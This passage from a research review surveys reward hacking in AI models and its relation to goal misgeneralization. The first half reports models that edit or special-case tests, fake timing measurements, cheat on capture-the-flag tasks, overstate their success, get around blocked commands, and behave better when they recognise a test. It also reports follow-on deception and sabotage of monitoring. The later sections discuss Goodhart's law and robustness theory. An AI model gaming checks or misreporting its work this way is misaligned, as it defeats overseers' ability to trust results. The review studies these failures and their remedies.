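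The models could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback after each failure. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repairs with a one-off change and 54% of those with a conflicting change. On the conflicting version, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, o3 passed 49%, and all eight models averaged 38%. Rates were much lower on the single-function problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with a one-off change.

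Models passed by editing the tests, recognizing particular test inputs and returning the expected answers, making comparisons succeed regardless of the values, or keeping a record of earlier calls so that the same input could produce different outputs. On the conflicting software repairs, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs.

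When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, which indicates that the models had relied on seeing the tests and had not passed by accident. It is harder to establish why a model did what an altered test required, because the benchmark measures only behavior. In one run, Opus 4.1 said it followed the test to stay compatible with older software, and the researchers could not tell whether this was a pretext or a misunderstanding.

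Zhong and colleagues also found that models exploited the impossible version of a task more often when its original version was easy. This doesn't necessarily contradict Thaman's result, because the two experiments tested different things. When a task is hard but solvable, its difficulty lowers the model's chance of passing honestly, which makes an exploit more valuable. On an impossible task, that chance is zero however easy the original was, and a model that struggles with the code may also struggle to find an exploit.

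### Exploits in frontier models

Evaluators have also found exploits on tasks that the model could have solved honestly. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that measures what advanced models can do, describes its tests of o3. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, its program retrieved the answer the scoring system had already calculated and stopped the system from measuring the real running time.

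An early version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. METR suggests that the difference may arise because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and different software connected the model to them.

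METR looked for exploits differently in the two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found exploits. HCAST scores have a maximum of 1, so exploits do not produce unusually high scores there. For those tasks, another language model flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. When METR checked runs by an older Claude model, both methods found the same two exploits, but the search for high scores missed two others and the language model missed one. Both published rates may therefore be considerably too low.

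A model may also exploit a test because it misunderstands the task. On some tasks, o3 reliably told METR that its exploits were what users wanted. On another task, however, it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan followed the user's intention. People received money for high scores on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one person who used an exploit of the kind that models use.

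The rates METR and others reported in 2026 were often higher, though they measure different things. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted an exploit in about 80% of runs on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, a figure that includes failed attempts. The company Cursor had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on another coding benchmark, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set-up.

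These figures come from tests, where the model has a score to improve. Transluce, a research organization, searched real coding sessions for cases where models exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and judged the behavior severe in nearly 2% of the sessions.

### Whether the rates have fallen

Developers report some of their own measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic gives its models coding problems with no honest solution, as in ImpossibleBench, and measures how often they exploit the tests, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction against exploits. The table combines figures from two summaries of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, one in *Reward Hacking* and one on the website AllThings.How.

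| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction against exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 exploited the tests as often as Opus 4.6 under the ordinary prompt but a third as often when both were told not to, so Opus 4.7 improved mostly at following the instruction. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same instruction raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6% but lowered Mythos Preview's from 13.3% to 3.8%.

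Later Claude models took shortcuts less often on an unfinished benchmark that plants them in its tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took them in about 30% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 10%, but describes its results as very tentative. In one environment, a line in the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's low rate on a recognizable test may therefore overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

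Some of Fable 5.2's exploits were also harder to notice. When the model described its solutions, it gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference was large enough to change what the solution did. On a separate task with a flawed scoring program, it moved work outside the part the program measured.

There is also no consistent trend with capability. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally exploited the tests more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, in which more capable models exploited the tests less overall. The impossible-task figures are the best for comparing models over time because the method stays similar. They show that models have become better at responding to instructions, but that exploitation under ordinary prompts has not fallen steadily.

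### Misconduct outside coding

Training that rewards exploiting a test can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, even though the exploit itself may do little harm. Anthropic studied this in November 2025 with models that learned to exploit rewards in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training it uses for its products. As Rogero recounts, learning these exploits drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, disruption of monitoring systems and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

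The tendency to exploit tests seems to spread more readily in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After training on examples of some exploits, models in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family used other exploits more often. Models in the Qwen 3 family did so only when the prompt explicitly asked for exploits, and they were slow to learn exploits through reinforcement learning. The experiments covered only exploits within coding, so they do not show whether either family would go on to sabotage or deceive.

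Anthropic greatly reduced the wider misconduct by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model can still learn the exploits, and engineers can still use them to find weaknesses in the tests, but exploiting the tests no longer violates the instructions.

One way to understand the effect is to compare two rules that a model could learn:

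| Rule | Prompt that permits exploits | Prompt that forbids exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the tests whenever this raises the score | Exploits | Exploits |
| Exploit the tests only with permission | Exploits | Tries to solve the task |

If training prompts forbid exploits but the tests still reward them, a model earns more reward by exploiting the tests regardless of instructions than by following the instructions, so training favours the rule that disregards instructions. If the prompts permit exploits, both rules earn the same reward, and the model can learn the one that respects instructions. The two rules lead to different behaviour later, when the prompts no longer permit exploits.

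The study is therefore evidence that how a model behaves after a distribution shift depends partly on whether the rewarded action broke or followed an instruction in training, even if the action itself was the same. Engineers could separate the blue-shelf robot's two rules only by moving the marked shelf, but here a change in the prompt altered what the model learned from an exploitable reward.

Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why inoculation works, and that it has known gaps. The review cites a 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common remedies can limit misconduct to particular contexts, where it is harder to notice, instead of removing it. The two rules in the table suggest how this might happen. Training with permission in every prompt does not penalize the first rule, and even a model that learned the second might misbehave in any situation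 that resembles the permission it had in training. Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation as one safeguard among several.

### Instructions and the option to stop

An instruction against exploits can also help after training, when it no longer affects what the reward reinforces, but the effect varies widely. METR tested four such instructions on a task where o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs without them. The rate was still 80% when the prompt asked o3 not to cheat, 70% when it asked o3 not to "reward hack", and 95% when it asked o3 to use only methods the designer intended. When the prompt described the work as helping Alzheimer's research and asked for no shortcuts, the rate was 70%. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so chance could explain these differences.

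Wording mattered much more in ImpossibleBench. The table shows how several changes affected the pass rate on tasks with conflicting tests, where lower is better.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt, single-function problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
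| Option to stop, software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop, software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several, software repairs | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which is impossible when the tests are wrong. A high rate of exploiting the tests under that prompt could partly reflect confusion about which instruction took priority. But GPT-5 and o3 still exploited the tests in more than 85% of the single-function problems under another prompt that didn't tell them to pass the tests. The strictest prompt, which told them to stop if a test was wrong, reduced o3's rate to 33%.

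The option to stop let a model that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a fixed phrase asking for a person's help. Without it, the model had to keep submitting programs after each failure, even if it had recognized that the task was impossible. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because models sometimes gave up on those too.

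Instructions had a large average effect on cheating in cybersecurity tasks, where the model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 such tasks with three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would count as failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a prompt against cheating increased it in four models. Models searched the web less often for published solutions and looked more often for answers in the system that ran the test.

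### Changes to the tests

Engineers can also make exploits harder by hiding the tests. This nearly eliminated passes on the impossible tasks, but it also lowered performance on the original benchmark. Tests can contain details that a written specification leaves out, so a model that cannot see the tests may write a reasonable program that fails.

As a compromise, Zhong and colleagues let models read the tests but not change them. This restored performance on the original tasks and was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on editing the tests. Models could still recognize test inputs or interfere with comparisons. The researchers recommend hiding the tests where possible and otherwise making them read-only.

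Their experiments used models that were already trained, so they do not show what a model would learn if its tests were hidden throughout training. Hidden tests should prevent it from earning reward by storing the expected answers, but they remain a proxy for correctness, because a program can pass them and still fail on inputs they don't cover.

When an exploit appears in training, METR suggests fixing the scoring program rather than penalizing the model. A penalty applies only to exploits that someone detects, so it can favour less obvious ones. Fixing the program removes the reward for that exploit even if no one notices the next attempt.

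When one exploit is blocked, a capable model may find another. The Qwen team blocked certain commands that gave its coding agents access to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. Rogero concludes that making environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but that preventing every form of it is usually not feasible. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misconduct.

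## How spurious correlation and reward hacking are related

A coding model that edits its tests and a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin are both competently doing something nobody wanted. Researchers disagree about whether these failures are the same problem. The answer affects which remedies are worth trying, because a method that prevents one failure may have no effect on the other, or may make it worse.

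### Three positions

Shah and colleagues treat reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as separate failures. An agent can exploit a flaw in its reward, but it can also pursue the wrong goal when every reward it received was correct, so a perfect reward would not solve the whole problem. Langosco and colleagues agree, and compare goal misgeneralization to a known difficulty in inferring rewards from behaviour, where several rewards can fit everything observed so far but differ in new situations. Marklund and colleagues also review the two as separate bodies of research.

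Another view is that reward hacking is a case of spurious correlation, with the spurious feature in the reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents a causal graph in which the path from style to predicted reward leads to reward hacking. The best argument for this view is that a reward model learns from data, so it can make the same mistake as a policy. The feeding robot's reward model confused two distances that its data never separated, just as the warehouse robot confused the mark with the colour. The argument also applies to hand-written rewards, because the engineers who rewarded beeps relied on a correlation they had seen in the older robot.

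Viewed broadly, both failures come from optimizing a proxy beyond the range where it works. This is a version of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. A proxy reward stands in for what the designers want, and a proxy goal stands in for the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links the two failures in this way. It also describes how reward hacking can lead to the other failure, when a model that learned to exploit one flawed evaluator goes on to exploit different flaws in new tasks. In that case, the faulty reward has taught the model a proxy goal.

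### Does the agent still score well on its training reward?

Langosco and colleagues tell the two failures apart by the agent's score on its training reward, which is low in goal misgeneralization and high in reward hacking. A small change to the warehouse example shows the limits of this test.

Suppose the engineers had carelessly written the reward as 1 for each parcel on the blue shelf. The marked shelf is always blue in the training building, so this reward matches the correct one on every run, and training produces the same robot. In 1,000 runs elsewhere, that robot delivers 250 parcels correctly. It scores 250 on the correct reward and 1,000 on the blue-shelf reward. Its behavior is goal misgeneralization if the engineers wrote the correct reward, and reward hacking if they wrote the blue-shelf one.

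Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a misspecified reward can produce a similar failure if it works in training but fails elsewhere. Their test shows whether the fault lies in the policy or the reward, which engineers need to know before repairing it, but not how the fault arose. In both versions of the warehouse, it arose because colour and mark always matched.

The test also needs a threshold for low reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition of goal-directed behaviour but not of low reward.

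### What brought the agent to the new situation?

The two could instead be distinguished by whether the environment changed or the agent's own optimization led it to unfamiliar states. In CoinRun, the researchers changed the environment by moving the coin. When a robot arm learned to spin instead of touching its target, the simulator had not changed, and training itself had led the arm to unfamiliar speeds. This suggests that spurious correlations fail when the environment changes, while optimization can produce reward hacking without any such change.

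Two grid worlds built by Shah and colleagues do not fit this division. In one, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys a monster on contact. One agent trained on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps did not have this problem. The monsters were gone both because the researchers had lengthened the runs and because the agent had destroyed them.

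In the other grid world, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always earned it more reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. It cut down too many trees even though the reward was correct and nobody had changed the environment.

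| Score on the training reward | The world changed | The agent's behaviour changed its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | CoinRun agent after the coin moves | Agent that cuts down every tree |
| High | Robot rewarded for the blue shelf, in new warehouses | Robot that scans one parcel repeatedly |

All four combinations are possible, so neither test can replace the other. The score shows what to repair, while the source of the change affects when engineers could notice the problem. During training, they can notice a change that the agent causes if they are measuring the right thing, but a change in the world may appear only after deployment.

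### How rarely a proxy reward is safe

If a proxy reward never ranked two policies the wrong way round, an agent could optimize it without risk. Skalse and colleagues prove that such proxies hardly exist. Their cleaning robot had a safe one, which left out the kitchen although each room was worth 1. But it was safe only because the robot either cleaned a room or did not. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy can reverse the true ranking:

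| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The general argument also uses randomness. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and some other policy is 60% of the way from worst to best on the proxy but 80% on the true reward. A robot could flip a weighted coin before each run to follow the best policy 70% of the time and the worst policy 30% of the time. This mixture is at 70% on both scales, so it scores higher than the other policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy is at the same point on both scales, so that the two rewards rank all policies identically, or if one of the rewards scores every policy the same.

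Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose actions at random at each step. The result also holds if the agent considers only policies nearly optimal on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

These reversals exist without any change in the environment, so an agent that generalized perfectly to new environments could still hack its reward. This favours treating the failures as separate. The theorem also fits the broadest view, because it implies that almost any proxy agrees with the true reward only over a limited range of policies. But it does not show that training will find a reversal. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition also counts harmless cases. For example, solving climate change would score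 badly on a dishwashing robot's proxy and very well on the true reward, but the robot is unlikely to discover how to do it while learning to wash dishes.

### Selection, intervention and Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its link to a goal. One of the relevant ones is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to situations where the measure and the goal are related differently than usual. The feeding robot's reward failed in this way once the spoon had passed the mouth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind of failure is hard to anticipate because typical behaviour does not reveal it.

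Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes how the measure and the goal are related. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies this idea to reward models that favour length, since optimizing their scores can produce longer answers that are no better.

Suppose a well-informed writer produces 300-word answers worth 8 points, and a poorly informed one produces 100-word answers worth 4. Choosing the longer of two answers selects the well-informed writer's and raises quality. Training the poorly informed writer to produce 300 words leaves the quality at 4. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "causal Goodhart" only for failures that come from an intervention, such as this training. They classify failures that come from selection alone as another type, even if someone overlooked a common cause. The term therefore fits reinforcement learning, which changes how a model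 writes, better than best-of-N selection, which picks among answers the model has already written.

Reward hacking can be seen as a case of spurious correlation, but the harm from a reward that relies on a given spurious feature depends on what the optimization can change. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm also depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If such gaps are common enough, too much optimization can be harmful rather than merely useless.

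Manheim and Garrabrant's definition is also too narrow for the broadest view, because it requires that optimization cause the breakdown. It covers the agent that cut down the trees but not CoinRun, where the agent went right as before and the researchers caused the breakdown by moving the coin.

### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that correctly capture some of what the designers value but omit the rest. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising income, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only income and engagement. Because resources are limited, the sum of the squares of the four quantities cannot exceed 100.

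Suppose the system starts with high variety and well-being, and no value can fall below 0:

| Stage | Income and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the true utility rise together at first, but the system keeps optimizing the proxy after true utility peaks, and true utility ends up lower than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large if an attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. Their main condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns.

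Income and engagement both contribute to the true utility throughout, so neither is a spurious feature here. The harm comes from taking resources away from everything else. This case is the clearest problem for the view that all reward hacking comes from spurious features. A defender of that view could reply that the designers relied on the early pattern, in which the proxy and the true utility rose together.

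### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study what an agent needs to know to cope with many distribution shifts. Their agent makes one decision and knows both its objective and how the environment has changed. They prove that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, if the agent's regret is low after every change in a broad class, its policy must contain an approximate causal model of whatever influences its success. The model is exact if the agent is optimal, and for small regret its error grows roughly in proportion to the regret.

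The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a road will be busy and earns 1 if it is right. The road is normally busy with probability $p$, but the agent learns that the police will close and empty it with probability $q$. Betting on "busy" is best as long as

$$(1-q)\,p > 0.5.$$

If an optimal agent switches its bet at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ must be $0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8$. Asking how the agent would bet under many different changes reveals the rest of the model.

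An agent that treats darkness as a sign of an empty road cannot be this robust, because it will make mistakes when someone changes the lighting. The theorem also implies that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee robustness from data that leave the causes ambiguous.

However, the theorem keeps the agent's objective fixed. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model lets an agent optimize any other objective in the same environment, including a faulty reward. The scanning robot can exploit its reward because it has learned that scanning causes beeps even without delivery. A robot that wrongly believed it had to deliver each parcel first would be more useful. Better causal knowledge can therefore prevent reliance on spurious correlations but worsen reward hacking, which is a strong argument for treating them as separate problems.

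The result doesn't cover tasks where the agent's decision affects its success by changing the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect it to hold for those tasks too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue long tasks in fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that related result to agents that randomize their actions or see only part of their environment.

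### Worst case over environments and over rewards

Max-min training and minimax regret both prepare an agent for an adversary, but they protect against different errors depending on what the adversary can choose.

| | Adversary picks the environment | Adversary picks the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The reward | The environment and the reference policy |
| Main assumption | The reward is correct wherever the adversary looks | The true reward is among those it may pick |
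| If this is wrong | The agent may train most on situations with a wrong reward | The guarantee no longer covers the true reward |

The method that Liu and colleagues tested on traffic and epidemics uses the set of all rewards with a given correlation to the proxy under the reference policy. Suppose engineers used the careless reward for the blue shelf as the proxy. In the training building, this reward and the correct one always agree, so their correlation is 1. The set then contains only the proxy, apart from differences of scale, and the penalty for departing from the reference policy disappears. The guarantee applies in that building but not in a warehouse where the marked shelf is a different colour.

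The adversary could choose the reward as well as the environment, but its choices would have to be limited, because otherwise it could make every action look bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot might do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, the choice with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. They get a more useful answer by assuming that the robot never wastes resources.

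### A maze with a faulty reward

A small example shows how regret-based training can amplify a rare error. Each maze contains a piece of cheese and a dish, and reaching either one ends the run. The designers always want the mouse to go to the cheese. In 999 of every 1,000 levels, the reward is 1 for the cheese and 0 for the dish. The remaining level has a striped floor, and a programming error swaps the two rewards there. The training program can calculate regret only from this faulty reward:

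| Policy | Regret, plain floor | Regret, striped floor | Average regret in training | Runs ending at the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the cheese | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 100% |
| Go to the dish only on striped floors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Ordinary training that tolerates an average loss of 0.02 can produce a mouse that always goes to the cheese. Regret-based training with the same tolerance rules out this mouse, because an adversary can raise its regret to 1 by picking only levels with striped floors. The mouse must instead go to the dish in at least 98% of runs on striped floors. The minimax regret theorem still holds, but it guarantees a high score on the wrong reward. If 90% of levels in deployment have striped floors, the mouse will reach the cheese in at most about 12% of runs.

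The result can be worse if the mouse cannot see the stripes. Suppose it goes to the cheese with probability $q$ in every level. Its regret is $1-q$ in correct levels and $q$ in faulty ones, so its maximum regret is lowest at $q = 0.5$. Even if only one level in a thousand is faulty, minimizing maximum regret makes the mouse miss the cheese half the time, whereas maximizing average reward would send it to the cheese every time.

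A better estimate of regret would only help the adversary find the fault sooner.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* leaves the problem of unreliable rewards in rare levels to future work, and no later experiment appears to have tested it. The closest evidence comes from image and data classifiers trained to do well on their worst group of examples. In *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), researchers flipped 20% of the labels in one of two large groups and left the other large group and a small one clean. Group DRO, which gives the most weight to the group with the highest error, trained only on the group with the wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of labels were wrong. In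 *DORO* (2021), wrong labels greatly harmed two worst-case methods but only slightly affected ordinary training.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) restricts the adversary to groups that are simple to describe, so that it cannot single out randomly mislabelled examples. This worked better than rival methods on noisy image data. It would probably not protect the mouse, because "levels with striped floors" is a very simple description and the adversary could still single out those levels.

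### Which remedies should carry over

Methods that break up misleading patterns for policies should also work for learned rewards, because both are learned from data. Several such methods have improved reward models. One pairs a prompt with answers to other prompts, which breaks up misleading patterns for a language model's reward as distinguishing levels do for a policy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning features that stay predictive across varied environments might also help an agent identify the true cause of its reward. None of these methods should help when a proxy omits something valuable, as in the recommendation example, because there is no misleading pattern to break.

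Correcting the reward should not help an agent that learned the wrong goal even though its reward was already correct. A penalty for leaving the reference policy should not help either if the agent's policy differs from the reference policy only after a distribution shift. In the training building, a robot that goes to the blue shelf moves exactly as one that goes to the marked shelf, so the penalty is zero. Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested their penalties on faulty rewards in simulators that did not change, so their results do not show how the penalties would perform after a shift.

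Training on more environments should not fix a reward that is wrong in all of them. It can make a rare error more common, as in the maze, and may make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites a similar warning by Ngo and colleagues that making an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could lead to worse outcomes.

Continued supervision has the best chance of helping with both failures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy can keep increasing true utility if the designers regularly update the proxy to cover what currently matters most, and if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. Similarly, designers could watch an agent with a proxy goal for failures after a distribution shift and retrain it with correct rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider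 a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain on the proxy is a gain in true utility. Such a limit could reduce the damage from a proxy goal too, but it would not make the CoinRun agent turn back for the coin.
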